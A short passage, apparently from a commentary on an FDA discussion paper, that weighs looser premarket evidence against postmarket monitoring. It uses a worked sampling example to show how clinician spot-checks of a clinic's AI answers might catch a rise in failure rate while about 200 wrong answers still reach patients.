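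Another question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppose a clinic releases 10,000 low-scored answers a month and clinicians read a random 100 of them. If a model update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 2%, the clinicians would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure that month. By the end of the month, the clinic would have released about 200 wrong answers, nearly all of which would have reached patients without a clinician reading them.
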